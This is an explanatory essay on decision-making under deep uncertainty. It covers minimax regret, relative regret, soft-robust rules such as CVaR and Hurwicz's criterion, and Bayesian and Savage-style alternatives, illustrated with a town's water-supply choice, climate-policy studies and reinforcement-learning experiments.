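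But minimax regret can fail in a similar way. Guggenberger and colleagues studied doctors who care about the median outcome, or another quantile, instead of the average. (A quantile is the level that a given share of outcomes falls below. For the median, that share is half.) They measured outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1 and assumed that the trial has a fixed number of patients on each treatment. Every rule then has a largest regret of 1, the highest possible, so minimax regret ranks them all equally.

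This happens because a tiny difference between treatments can have a large effect on the median. If the only outcomes are failure (0) and success (1), the median jumps from 0 to 1 as the success rate passes 50 per cent. Two treatments with success rates just above and just below 50 per cent are almost impossible to tell apart in a trial, but choosing the worse one gives a median of 0 instead of 1, which is the largest possible regret.

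In another version, doctors already know the relevant quantile for the old treatment and test only the new one. Under minimax regret, they never use the new treatment if the known quantile is above 1/2. If it is below 1/2, always using the new treatment satisfies the rule, whatever the trial finds. So the rule's good results with averages do not carry over to every goal. Where evidence cannot settle which treatment is better, a health service may also be able to limit its regret by giving each treatment to some patients.

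### Climate policy with six models

Climate policy is a larger example of the same approach. Governments must weigh the cost of reducing emissions against the damage from warming, and climate models give different forecasts of that warming. Researchers often average the forecasts, but Manski (2026), in *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy*, argues that there is no compelling basis for weighting the models equally. He also quotes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which acknowledges that there is no universal method for choosing other weights.

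Minimax regret doesn't need weights. In *Addressing partial identification in climate modeling and policy analysis*, Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021) used it with six prominent climate models as the scenarios. They compared six policies, each the best if one particular model were correct.

The same researchers then added a second uncertainty, about the discount rate, in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022). The discount rate sets how much less a cost counts for each year it lies in the future. In their model, $100 of damage a century from now counts as $37 today at a rate of 1 per cent, but only 9 cents at 7 per cent. Economists disagree about the right rate, partly because they disagree about what the present owes to future generations.

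DeCanio and colleagues combined the six models with seven discount rates, from 1 to 7 per cent, to make 42 scenarios. They compared 43 policies: the best one for each scenario, and a policy of not reducing emissions at all. The payoffs were the cost of cutting emissions plus the damage from warming. The table below gives the largest regret of the policies for four of the seven rates, using the middle assumptions about costs and damages. The models run from least to most sensitive, and the last predicts about 55 per cent more warming than the first for the same emissions.

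| Climate model the policy assumes | 1% discount rate | 2% discount rate | 3% discount rate | 7% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFDL (United States) | 0.431 | 2.099 | 4.394 | 13.467 |
| Beijing Climate Center | 0.361 | 1.030 | 2.486 | 9.485 |
| First Institute of Oceanography (China) | 0.383 | 0.860 | 2.157 | 8.684 |
| Hadley Centre (United Kingdom) | 0.483 | 0.339 | 1.071 | 5.629 |
| IPSL (France) | 0.505 | 0.273 | 0.919 | 5.128 |
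| MIROC (Japan) | 0.526 | 0.290 | 0.783 | 4.655 |

Minimax regret chooses the policy based on the French IPSL model and a discount rate of 2 per cent. This policy balances the risk of cutting emissions too little against the risk of cutting them too much. Its largest regret is 0.273, which occurs if the right rate is 1 per cent and the most sensitive model is correct, because it then cuts too little. If the right rate is 4 per cent and the least sensitive model is correct, it cuts too much and has a regret of 0.270. Not reducing emissions has a largest regret of 44.201.

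A planner who minimised the highest cost would instead prepare only for the scenario with the lowest discount rate and the most sensitive model, because any given path of emissions reductions costs the most there. This planner would pick the policy in the bottom left corner of the table. That policy's largest regret is 0.526, nearly twice that of the minimax regret choice, because it leads to too much spending if the future turns out to be milder.

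DeCanio and colleagues repeated the calculation with nine combinations of assumptions about costs and damages. The chosen policy always used a 2 per cent discount rate and one of the three most sensitive climate models, but not always the same one. With the middle assumptions, it would limit peak warming to about 1.6°C even if the most sensitive model were correct. The peak stayed below 2°C in seven of the nine cases and reached 2.7°C in the worst, where cutting emissions was most expensive and warming did the least damage.

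These temperatures are only as reliable as the simple model that produced them. The model assumes a single baseline path in which emissions grow for most of this century, and it lets governments remove carbon dioxide from the air on a scale that the researchers themselves call highly speculative. Manski adds that the costs and damages are uncertain, and that counting only total world output ignores how welfare is distributed among people. Dominitz and Manski see no reason to think that any of the six models is correct.

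The list of policies also leaves out compromises that do well in every scenario without being the best in any, because each listed policy except doing nothing is the best one for some scenario. A town that drew up its list this way would leave out plan B and choose plan D, which has a largest regret of 48. Similarly, some unlisted climate policy may have a largest regret below 0.273.

The researchers also see the rule as a way to build consensus. If people disagree about the discount rate or the right climate model, minimax regret picks the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall across their viewpoints. The viewpoints can include outright scepticism. In *Climate Policies Under Climate Model Uncertainty*, Rezai and van der Ploeg derive maximin and minimax regret policies from the climate components of three well-known economic models, plus one based on President Trump's sceptical view.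 In a scenario where cutting emissions brings no benefit, all the money spent on cuts counts as regret.

### Relative regret

A shortfall of 20 points may seem more serious when the best possible payoff is 40 than when it is 400. *Relative regret* accounts for this by dividing the regret in each scenario by the best payoff in that scenario. Minimising the largest relative regret maximises the share of the best payoff that is guaranteed whichever scenario is true.

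| Plan | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Largest relative regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 52% | 68% | 68% |
| B | 50% | 35% | 33% | 50% |
| C | 20% | 0% | 68% | 68% |
| D | 100% | 57% | 0% | 100% |

The town still chooses plan B, which always gives at least half of the best possible payoff. But plan D falls from second place to last, because it gives nothing in a severe drought. Without plan B, the town would choose plan D under ordinary regret, while plans A and C would tie under relative regret.

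Computer scientists use the same idea to judge algorithms that must act before they have all the information. The *competitive ratio* compares an algorithm's result with the result of one that knows the future. Suppose a skier can rent skis for $10 a day or buy them for $100, and doesn't know how many days the season will last. If she rents for nine days and buys on the tenth, she spends at most $190, when buying on the first day would have cost $100, so she never pays more than 1.9 times the lowest possible cost.

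Relative regret needs a meaningful zero on the payoff scale. If the town measured benefits from a higher starting point, so that every score fell by 15, the ordinary regrets would not change. But plan B's largest relative regret would rise to 80 per cent, while those of plans A and C would rise to only 77 per cent, so B would no longer be chosen. Relative regret therefore suits quantities such as money or litres of water better than scores with an arbitrary zero, and it does not work if the best payoff in a scenario is zero or negative.

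### Payoffs that nobody can now obtain

Critics may object that regret counts things that no longer matter. If the town builds the small reservoir and the river holds up, residents get 84 points. They might have had 126 from the large reservoir, but they get no benefit from points they missed.

One reply is that the town applies the rule before it builds anything, when all four plans are still possible, so choosing plan D really would yield 126 points if the river holds up. Regret measures how much of that score the town would give up by choosing another plan, much as an investor compares a fund's return with that of other investments over the same period.

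With trusted probabilities, the option with the lowest expected regret is always the one with the highest expected payoff, because the best payoffs add the same amount to every option's expected regret. The best payoffs do not cancel out when only the largest regret counts, so an option that nobody chooses can affect how two others rank. The objection is stronger here, because the town has to accept that plan D's 126 points are relevant to a choice between plans A and B.

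Minimax regret may accept a terrible result if it is close to the best possible in that scenario. This is reasonable if every option is terrible there, since the choice can't prevent the harm. If some option does prevent it, the others have a large regret. In one version of the town's problem, the taps run dry below 35 points, that outcome is worth −1,000, and scores above 40 are worth at most 5 extra points. Plans B, C and D then each have a regret of 1,040 in scenario 1. Plan A always gives 40 and no plan can score above 45, so plan A's regret is at most 5, and minimax regret chooses it, as maximin does. The rule protects against avoidable disasters if the payoffs reflect how bad they are.

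### Scenarios with large stakes

The largest regrets tend to come from scenarios where the options differ most, and one such scenario can decide the choice. For example, raising plan D's 126 to 200 raises plan B's largest regret from 42 to 116, so the town switches from plan B to plan D. It would switch even if everyone suspected that such a good outcome was unlikely.

The climate results depend heavily on one scenario. For 37 of the 43 policies, the largest regret occurs when the discount rate is 1 per cent and the most sensitive model is correct. A low rate gives much more weight to damage in the distant future, which increases the possible losses. Under the Hadley Centre's model, the regret from not cutting emissions is about 136 times as large at 1 per cent as at 5 per cent. The rule therefore favours a low discount rate because low rates produce larger totals, and this is not evidence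 that 2 per cent is the correct rate. People who favour a high rate could fairly ask why their opponents' losses should count for more.

A supporter of the rule can answer that large stakes ought to matter. A choice that could lose 100 points deserves more attention than one that could lose 2. Expected value also gives large differences more influence, but it reduces that influence when a scenario is improbable, whereas ordinary minimax regret treats every listed scenario alike. Dominitz and Manski propose a version that multiplies the regret in each scenario by a weight, for choosers who take some scenarios more seriously than others.

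Relative regret is another partial remedy. If plan D's payoff is raised to 200, plan B's largest relative regret is 58 per cent, still the lowest of the four plans, so the town would keep plan B. In the climate example, not cutting emissions costs about 12 times as much as the best policy at a 1 per cent discount rate and about 1.5 times as much at 5 per cent, so the low rate still matters more, but by a much smaller margin.

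Dividing by the best payoff can also give too much influence to scenarios where little is at stake. If the best plan in some scenario scored only 2 points, a plan that scored 0 there would have a relative regret of 100 per cent. The town would then reject it in favour of a plan that lost 90 of a possible 100 points in another scenario.

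## Soft robustness: protection that weakens by degrees

"Soft robustness" refers to several rules that relax maximin's exclusive focus on the lowest payoff. They do so in different ways and can lead to different choices from the same table.

- The *mean-worst mix* is a weighted average of an option's average payoff and its lowest payoff.
- *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average payoff over the worst share of the scenarios, such as the worst tenth.
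- *Hurwicz's rule* uses a weighted average of an option's best and worst payoffs.
- An *ordered weighted average* sorts each option's payoffs from lowest to highest and gives each position a weight.
- *Averaging under a fixed prior* gives each scenario a weight in advance and ranks options by their weighted average payoff.
- A *graded guarantee* is strongest for probabilities close to a central estimate and weakens as they become more extreme.

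*Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient* (Derman, Mankowitz and colleagues, 2018) explains the motive for soft robustness with a choice between two careers. A person who wants to make money can found a company, which may bring a fortune or end in bankruptcy, or teach in a school for low pay with almost no risk. Maximin favours teaching however promising the company is. A softer rule can favour the company if its prospects are good enough, while still counting the chance of bankruptcy against it.

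### Mixing the average with the worst case

The mean-worst mix gives an option the score

λ × (average payoff) + (1 − λ) × (lowest payoff)

A higher λ means a softer rule. The table shows how the town's choice changes with λ.

| Plan | Lowest payoff | Average payoff | Score | Chosen when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: recycling plant | 40 | 40 | 40 | below 0.4 |
| C: leak repair and farm water | 32 | 52 | 32 + 20λ | between 0.4 and 12/13 (about 0.92) |
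| B: small reservoir | 20 | 53 | 20 + 33λ | between 12/13 and 20/21 (about 0.95) |
| D: large reservoir | 0 | 54 | 54λ | above 20/21 |

Plan C is the best choice over more than half of the range because moving to it from plan A lowers the worst result by 8 points but raises the average by 12. Moving from C to B lowers the worst result by another 12 points and raises the average by only 1, and moving from B to D lowers the worst result by 20 more for the same 1-point gain. Only a town that cares almost exclusively about the average would make either of those further moves.

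The idea is nearly as old as maximin. Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed a compromise for statisticians who have a rough idea of the probabilities from past experience but do not fully trust it. The statistician sets a limit on how much worse the worst case may be than the minimax result, then picks the procedure within that limit that has the best average result under the guessed probabilities. Koenker and Gu (2026), in *Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, apply this method to estimating many unknown quantities from noisy measurements, to make the estimates depend less on the initial guess.

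For the town, the limit is how many points its guarantee may fall below plan A's 40. If the town guesses that the scenarios are equally likely, it must build plan A when the limit is below 8 points. It would choose plan C when the limit is at least 8 but below 20, plan B when it is at least 20 but below 40, and plan D when it is 40 or more.

Systems Analysis Wiki's *Hodges-Lehmann criterion* names the weighted mix after the two statisticians, although a limit and a mix can lead to different choices. If plan B paid 82 instead of 84 when the river holds up, no value of λ would select it, because either C or D would always score higher. A limit of 20 to just under 40 points would still select B.

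### Averaging over the worst scenarios

To calculate an option's CVaR, the chooser sorts the scenarios from worst to best for that option and averages the payoffs over the worst share, β. *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (Xie, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) points out that the result is the ordinary average when the share is 100 per cent and approaches maximin as the share shrinks to zero. On a finite list, it equals maximin once the share covers no more than one scenario.

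If the town averages the two worst of its three scenarios, plan A scores 40, plan B 37.5, plan C 36 and plan D 18, so the town chooses plan A. When the share to be averaged is not a whole number of scenarios, the average includes only part of the last one. The worst 80 per cent of three scenarios is 2.4 scenarios, so the town counts the two worst in full and four tenths of the best. Plan B then scores (20 + 55 + 0.4 × 84) / 2.4 = 45.25, ahead of C at 44, A at 40 and D at 36.

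The town chooses plan A for shares up to about 70 per cent, plan B from there to about 98 per cent, and plan D above that. It never chooses plan C, which the mean-worst mix favours. The mix gives extra weight only to the lowest payoff, where C is 12 points ahead of B. CVaR gives the two lowest payoffs equal weight once the share covers both, and B's second-lowest payoff is 55 to C's 40, so B's two lowest add up to more. Two planners who both want "some protection, but not too much" could therefore disagree at every setting of their rules except the most extreme ones.

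The *percentile criterion*, which is easy to confuse with CVaR, ranks options by the payoff they reach in at least a given share of scenarios. If that share is two thirds, plan B is the best of the town's plans, because it reaches 55 in two scenarios out of three. B would still rank first if its payoff in a severe drought were −1,000 points instead of 20. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the percentile criterion for ignoring both the very worst outcomes and average performance. They use CVaR to account for the worst outcomes and mix it with the average to account for average performance.

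CVaR is more useful when the list of scenarios is long. The worst tenth of the Bureau of Reclamation's 400 river-flow sequences would be 40 sequences, so a plan's score would no longer depend on one extreme drought alone.

### Hurwicz's rule and the payoffs in the middle

Hurwicz's rule scores an option as α times its best payoff plus (1 − α) times its worst, where α measures the chooser's optimism. Plan A always scores 40, plan B 20 + 64α, plan C 32 + 52α, and plan D 126α. The town chooses plan A until α reaches 2/13 (about 0.15), then plan C until 16/37 (about 0.43), then plan D, and never chooses plan B.

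Analysts often set α to one half. At that value the town would build the large reservoir, which is worth nothing in a severe drought, because its score, half of 126, is higher than any other plan's. Hurwicz's rule therefore protects the town less than its place between pessimism and optimism might suggest.

A more basic fault is that payoffs between the best and the worst have no effect. Suppose an engineer found a way to raise plan D's payoff in a moderate drought from 36 to 100 without changing its other payoffs. The improved plan would dominate the original, but Hurwicz's rule would rank them equally whatever the value of α. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew uses an example of this kind in *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* to argue that the rule is too narrow. Changing the weights would not help, because every rule that uses only the best and worst payoffs has the same fault, even if its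 weights vary with the size of those payoffs. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, Hurwicz was mainly interested in this whole class of rules.

One remedy is to include the average payoff in the rule again. Gaspars-Wieloch proposes two procedures that combine Hurwicz's optimism index with Laplace's equal-weight average. Both add a second parameter that determines which of an option's payoffs count as relatively good or bad.

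Another approach, the ordered weighted average, gives each position in the sorted list of outcomes its own weight. Maximin, the mean-worst mix, CVaR with equally weighted scenarios and Hurwicz's rule are special cases.

| Rule | Weight on lowest payoff | Weight on middle payoff | Weight on highest payoff | Town's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| CVaR, two worst scenarios | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | A |
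| Mean-worst mix, λ = 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | C |
| Gradually falling weights | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | C |
| Equal-weight average | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | D |
| Hurwicz's rule, α = 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | D |

The weights apply to positions in the ranking of a plan's payoffs, not to particular scenarios. The middle weight applies to scenario 2 for plan B, because 55 is B's middle payoff, but to scenario 3 for plan C. If every weight is above zero, an option that dominates another always scores higher, so the improved plan D would beat the original.

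Kishor, Ghosh and Zhao (2024), in *Generalized Ordered Weighted Aggregation Robustness to Solve Uncertain Single Objective Optimization Problems*, apply the method to costs and credit it to Ronald Yager. In one example they average the three highest of four costs, which is CVaR over the worst three quarters. They also use a more general version that raises each cost to a chosen power before averaging and takes the matching root afterwards, so that high costs count for more.

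In Sniedovich's example of protection against natural disasters, the rule with equal weights and a power of 1 is the plain average, and it selects low protection, at an average cost of $6 million. Squaring the costs changes the choice to medium protection. The rule selects very high protection, the min-max choice, only when the power is above about 20. Like relative regret, such a rule needs costs with a meaningful zero.

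Pettigrew also proposes axioms for ordered weighted averages, but one of them is too strong as he states it. It requires that if option A is as good as B, and C is as good as D, then adding the payoffs of A and C in each scenario must give a total as good as adding those of B and D. A chooser who disregards the scenarios' labels finds an option that pays 10 and 0 in two scenarios as good as one that pays 0 and 10. Adding 10 and 0 to each turns the first into 20 and 0 and the second into 10 and 10. The axiom makes these totals equally good, which rules out any caution. Pettigrew's proof needs the axiom only for options whose payoffs rank the scenarios in the same order. With that restriction, cautious weights satisfy it.

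### A guarantee that weakens

Ordinary robust optimisation gives the same guarantee for every probability distribution in a set and none for distributions outside it. In *A Soft Robust Model for Optimization Under Ambiguity* (2010), Ben-Tal, Bertsimas and Brown replace this with a graded guarantee. They surround a central distribution with larger and larger sets of distributions, and let the guaranteed expected payoff fall as the sets grow.

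Suppose the town takes equal probabilities as its centre, and accepts a guarantee that falls by 4 points for each tenth of the probability that moves from one scenario to another. Plan C scores 48 under this rule, which means its expected payoff is at least 48 if the scenarios are equally likely, at least 44 if a tenth of the probability has moved, and at least 40 if a fifth has. Plans A, B and D score 40, 45 and about 25, so the town chooses plan C.

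The 40-point figure is adjustable, and raising it makes the rule softer. The town would choose plan A below 16 points, C from 16 to 61, B from 61 to 123, and D above 123.

This rule leads to a formula that covers most of soft robustness. Let c(p) be the number of points by which the guarantee is weaker at distribution p than at the centre. An option with score v must have an expected payoff of at least v − c(p) under every p. That means v can be no higher than the expected payoff plus c(p), whichever distribution is true. The highest possible score is the smallest of these sums, and the rule chooses the option a that achieves

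max over a of [ min over p of ( Σ p(s) u(a, s) + c(p) ) ]

In the game against Nature, Nature now chooses a probability distribution p over the scenarios and incurs a penalty, c(p), for choosing an extreme one. The chooser has to take a distribution seriously when its penalty is low, but can ignore it when its penalty is infinite. Economists call preferences of this form *variational*, after work by Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini in 2006.

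Different penalties produce different rules. In the table, q is the central distribution, which in the town's case gives each scenario a probability of 1/3.

| Rule | Distributions without a penalty | All other distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Every distribution | None remain |
| Expected value | Only q | Infinite penalty |
| CVaR over the worst share β | Those where no p(s) is above q(s)/β | Infinite penalty |
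| Mean-worst mix | Those where no p(s) is below λq(s) | Infinite penalty |
| Graded guarantee | q | Penalty grows with distance from q |

Under maximin, Nature can put all the probability on an option's worst scenario without penalty, so the option's score is its lowest payoff. Nature cannot change the probabilities used to calculate expected value.

For CVaR, Nature can raise a scenario's probability only up to a ceiling. If CVaR averages over the two worst of three equally likely scenarios, β is 2/3 and the ceiling is 1/2. Nature minimizes the expected payoff by giving each of those two scenarios a probability of 1/2, so the expected payoff is the average of their payoffs.

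The mean-worst mix sets a minimum probability for each scenario instead of a maximum. With λ = 1/2, each of the three scenarios keeps a probability of at least 1/6, and the remaining 1/2 can be distributed in any way. The worst case puts all of it on the scenario with the plan's lowest payoff, raising that scenario's probability to 2/3. Plan C's score is then 2/3 × 32 + 1/6 × 84 + 1/6 × 40 = 42, the same as half its average payoff plus half its lowest payoff.

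Lobo and colleagues prove that their mix of average and CVaR limits how far Nature can lower or raise each scenario's probability. If the two parts have equal weight and the CVaR covers the worst 30 per cent, for instance, Nature can change each probability to anything between half and about 2.2 times its original value. Gilboa and Schmeidler's maximin over a set of distributions covers the general case where every penalty is either zero or infinite.

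Hurwicz's rule doesn't fit the formula. Suppose one option pays 90, 0 and 0 across three scenarios, a second pays 0, 90 and 0, and a third pays their average of 45, 45 and 0. Under any distribution, the third option's expected payoff plus the penalty is the average of the first two options' sums, so its score under the common formula can't be below the average of their scores. Hurwicz's rule scores the first two at 90α and the third at only 45α, so an option scores lower for spreading its good results over more scenarios.

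By the same test, other ordered weighted averages fit the formula if and only if their weights never increase from the lowest payoff to the highest. With three scenarios, Hurwicz's rule fails whenever α is above zero, because it puts zero weight on the middle payoff and positive weight on the highest.

### An investment test

Ben-Tal, Bertsimas and Brown tested their method on asset allocation, the problem of dividing money among different kinds of investment, using historical market data over a 25-year investment horizon. For comparison, they built portfolios with standard robust optimisation, which offers a single guarantee. They measured how both sets of portfolios performed on returns outside the data used to build them.

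The graded guarantee gave a higher average return in every case tested, and the bad results became only slightly worse, which is what supporters of soft robustness hope for. But the test covers a single 25-year stretch of market history, too short to contain many severe crashes, so it is better evidence about the gain in average returns than about how the portfolios would do in a disaster.

### Pests, tumours and stock control

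Lobo and colleagues ran some early tests in reinforcement learning, where a program works out how to act over many steps. The program had only a limited record of past events, so many models of the world fit that record, and these models served as the scenarios. The researchers scored each policy (a plan that sets an action for every situation) by a mix of its average result and its CVaR.

In the first test, a simulated farmer had to decide how strong a pesticide to use, if any, as the number of pests changed. The program saw 300 steps of one growing history and generated 100 possible models of how pests multiply. It gave equal weight to the average profit and to the average over the worst 30 per cent of models. The researchers compared the result with two other policies:

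- A policy designed for the average model had the highest average profit, but also a substantial chance of losing more than $5,000.
- A policy designed for the percentile criterion was safer than that, but it had a lower average profit and still left a risk of very large losses.

The soft policy balanced average and bad results better than the earlier robust methods. But the researchers used the same 100 models to design the policies and to judge them, so the list of scenarios was guaranteed to be right. The test therefore gives little evidence of how well a soft policy works when the list is wrong.

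A second, more demanding test used a simulator of tumour growth. Each month the program decided whether to give a patient chemotherapy, and the researchers judged it on a fresh set of models. They put 25, 75 or 100 per cent of the weight on the worst tenth of models. With a suitable weight, their method did better on both measures than one rival based only on the average and another based only on the worst case.

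On the models used for training, putting more weight on the bad cases improved results in those cases, and putting less weight on them improved the average, as expected. This pattern did not fully hold on the fresh models. Lowering λ may therefore fail to add protection if the true situation differs from the listed scenarios.

The third test concerned a shop that orders a single product without knowing demand. It bought each unit for $3.99, sold it for $4.99 and had room for 50 units. The program generated 100 possible demand models from 50 observations of past demand. Here, as expected, putting more weight on the worst fifth of models raised profit in those models and lowered average profit. A method that protected against a large region of possible models did very badly on both measures. A less cautious percentile method matched the soft method's average profit but earned less in the worst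 models when the soft method put all its weight on them.

Xie and colleagues later extended CVaR to harder tasks, training simulated robots for environments that differed in ways the robots could not fully observe. In one task, a robot arm had to insert a peg into one of two boxes. The nearer box accepted only small pegs, and the arm could not measure its peg in advance. Their method had better worst-case results in new environments than earlier methods, including ones that optimised for the worst case directly. But it also narrowed down the possible environments as the robot acted, so softness alone may not explain the improvement.

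### What softness saves

The argument for soft robustness is that strict protection often sacrifices a lot for a small benefit. In Sniedovich's disaster example, min-max selects an option that costs $6 million more in each of four scenarios to save $1 million in the fifth. The mean-worst mix switches from very high protection to high protection once λ, the weight on the mean, is above about 0.18, so even a little concern for ordinary results is enough to change the choice.

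In *Reducing conservatism in Robust Optimization*, Roos and Den Hertog trace excessive caution partly to the assumption that a solution may not break any requirement in any scenario. In practice, many requirements are less strict. A city can ask residents to stop watering their lawns in one bad summer, and a delivery firm can pay for a few late parcels. It makes sense to weigh such violations instead of ruling them out.

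If a requirement is absolute, a soft rule is dangerous unless the payoffs reflect how bad it is to break that requirement. In the version of the town's problem where a score below 35 means dry taps and is replaced by −1,000, the mean-worst mix chooses plan A at every λ, because every other plan has a negative average as well as a very bad worst case. If the town kept the original scores, a λ of one half would lead it to choose plan C, and the taps would run dry in a severe drought.

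### Who chooses λ?

The payoff table does not determine how soft the rule should be. The town can reach any of its four plans by choosing a suitable λ, so an official who already favours the large reservoir could set λ to 0.96 and present the result as a robust analysis. Two careful planners with the same data could also disagree because one uses 0.3 and the other 0.5.

Supporters can reply that maximin also fixes λ, at 0, and that the equal-weight average fixes it at 1. A chooser who finds 0.5 arbitrary needs a reason to think 0 is less arbitrary. Showing the result for every λ, as in the town's case, also helps, because residents who would accept anything from 0.4 to 0.9 can all agree on plan C without settling on a number. Hodges and Lehmann's limit may be easier to discuss, because people can say how many points of protection they would give up more readily than they can interpret a weight.

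*Confidence and decision* (Hill, 2013) offers a more principled approach. People hold some probability judgements more confidently than others, and Hill's rule requires more confidence when the stakes are higher. In a minor decision, the town might act on its best guess about the river. For a reservoir that will last a century, it would use only the judgements it is very sure of, which leaves a larger set of possible probabilities and leads to a more cautious choice. This explains why the same person might reasonably be bold in one decision and careful in another. The choice is still partly personal, since people can differ in how much confidence they demand for the same stakes.

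### Expected value under another name?

Derman and colleagues define their soft-robust objective as a policy's average result across the possible models, weighted by a distribution chosen in advance. Putting more weight on pessimistic models makes the policy more cautious, and putting all the weight on one model removes the protection against error. In a single choice from a payoff table, maximising this objective is the same as maximising expected value. The town needs no special rule for deep uncertainty if it trusts the weights, and calling the result robust is no reason to trust them.

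The objection also partly applies to the mean-worst mix. All four of the town's plans do worst in scenario 1, so with λ = 1/2 Nature would choose probabilities of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 for every plan. The town would rank the plans the same way if it believed those probabilities and used expected value.

But the two methods can choose differently when options have different worst scenarios. Suppose one option pays 10 and 0 in two scenarios, another pays 0 and 10, and a third pays 4 in both. The mean-worst mix chooses the third whenever λ is below 0.8. Expected value never chooses it, because one of the first two has an expected payoff of at least 5 whatever the probabilities. The mix, CVaR and the graded guarantee can therefore represent a dislike of uncertainty that no single set of probabilities can.

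Soft robust rules still need a central distribution, and the choice can depend on it. If the town used probabilities of 60, 20 and 20 per cent for the average and kept λ at one half, plan A would score 40 and plan C 38, so the town would switch from C to A. Using equal weights doesn't remove this dependence, because splitting one scenario into two changes the average. A soft rule reduces the influence of probabilities that the town doesn't trust, but only maximin, at λ = 0, removes it.

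## Two rival views: assign probabilities, or settle for good enough

Bayesian decision theorists think the town doesn't need maximin, minimax regret or the soft rules, and should instead estimate the probability of each of the three scenarios, however roughly, and choose the plan with the highest expected value. Many policy analysts think the evidence is too poor to support such estimates. They would have the town decide what result is acceptable, then choose the plan that achieves it in as many scenarios as possible.

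### The case for stating probabilities

Bayesians measure a belief by the bets a person would accept. Frank Ramsey developed this idea at Cambridge in the 1920s, linking a probability of 1/3 to a willingness to bet at odds of 2 to 1. To find an engineer's probability for a severe drought, a colleague could offer a choice between two bets with the same prize. One wins if the river shrinks severely, and the other wins if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red. The engineer would probably bet on the drought if only one ball were red, and on the urn if 99 were. If the engineer is indifferent between the bets when 40 balls are red, the engineer's probability for the drought is 40 per cent. The method works even without statistics on such droughts.

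Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, accepts part of this argument, although his examples became the best-known objection to the Bayesian view. The economist G. L. S. Shackle had imagined a cricket match in which the throw of a die decides who bats first, Australia on a one and England on any other number. Shackle thought the only meaningful answer to "Who will bat first?" was that we do not know. Ellsberg replies that most people would happily bet on England and offer good odds.

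A rule that ignores probabilities also discards information. Maximin selects plan A whether the engineers put the chance of a severe drought at 1 per cent or 90 per cent. At 1 per cent, with the other two scenarios equally likely, plan D has an expected payoff of about 80, twice that of plan A. Mogensen and Thorstad quote the philosopher John Broome, who admits that the evidence on climate change does not fix the probabilities but still advises policymakers to "do your best with probabilities and values". The town must build something, and other people can at least see and dispute a stated guess at the probabilities.

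### Savage's axioms

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), published three years after he proposed minimax regret, Savage argued that consistent choice requires probabilities. *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains how he combined two earlier results. Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had derived probabilities from coherent betting with money. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had started with known probabilities and derived utilities, numbers that measure how much a person values each outcome. Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences alone.

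The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out his six main axioms, which in plain terms are:

- A person can compare any two options, and the comparisons are transitive.
- If two options have the same outcome in some scenario, that shared outcome does not affect which one the person prefers. This is the *sure-thing principle*.
- The ranking of outcomes is the same in every scenario.
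- The size of a prize does not affect which event the person would rather bet on.
- The person is not indifferent between all options.
- If one option is better than another, changing the outcome of either in a sufficiently improbable event does not reverse the preference.

Savage proved that anyone who satisfies these axioms ranks options as if maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities. A person whose choices fit no set of probabilities therefore violates at least one axiom.

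Plans A and C both pay 40 if the river holds up, so under Savage's sure-thing principle, that payoff should not affect the choice between them. It does affect the choice under maximin, which ranks A above C but would rank them equally if both paid 0 in that scenario. The same change would switch the choice under a mean-worst mix with λ = 0.3 from A to C.

The theorem leaves the choice of probabilities open, so a town could satisfy every axiom while putting the chance of a severe drought at 1 per cent or 90 per cent. It assumes that people have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to scenarios, including absurd ones, such as enjoying a full river during a severe drought. It also requires events of arbitrarily small probability, which the town could add only by dividing its scenarios further, for example by the results of repeated coin tosses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of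 Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* adds that the probabilities derived from someone's choices need not match that person's beliefs.

### Equal weights

Laplace's rule, the equal-weight average that selects plan D for the town, is usually based on the *principle of insufficient reason*. Under this principle, someone with no reason to think one possibility more likely than another should treat them as equally likely.

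The reasoning works well for a die, because its six sides are physically alike, but the town's scenarios are only the categories its engineers happened to choose. Different categories can change the town's choice even though the river is the same. If the engineers divided severe droughts into those that begin within ten years and those that begin later, there would be four scenarios with a probability of 1/4 each. Severe droughts would then have a total probability of 1/2, and the town would switch to plan C. With six kinds of severe drought, the total would be 3/4, and the town would choose plan A.

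In 1966 Martin Starr proposed the *domain criterion* because he thought Laplace's rule depended too much on one set of probabilities. As Mogensen and Thorstad explain, Starr's rule gives equal weight to every possible set of probabilities and selects the option with the highest expected value under the largest share of them. Plans C and D each have the highest expected value under about 45 per cent of the possible sets, plan A under 7 per cent and plan B under 2.5 per cent. The rule selects plan D, whose share is larger than plan C's by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

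### How likely is a severe drought?

A Bayesian does not need exact probabilities if a rough estimate leads to the same choice. Suppose scenarios 2 and 3 are equally likely, and let p be the probability of scenario 1, the severe drought. The expected payoffs are 40 for plan A, 69.5 − 49.5p for plan B, 62 − 30p for plan C and 81 − 81p for plan D.

| Probability of a severe drought | Plan with the highest expected payoff |
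|---|---|
| Below about 0.365 | D: large reservoir |
| About 0.365 to 0.385 | B: small reservoir |
| About 0.385 to 0.733 | C: leak repair and farm water |
| Above about 0.733 | A: recycling plant |

If one engineer puts the chance at 40 per cent and another at 70, they disagree widely about the river, but both should choose plan C. If everyone puts the chance below a third, they should all choose plan D. People can therefore use a rough estimate of one probability to settle a dispute that the other rules leave open.

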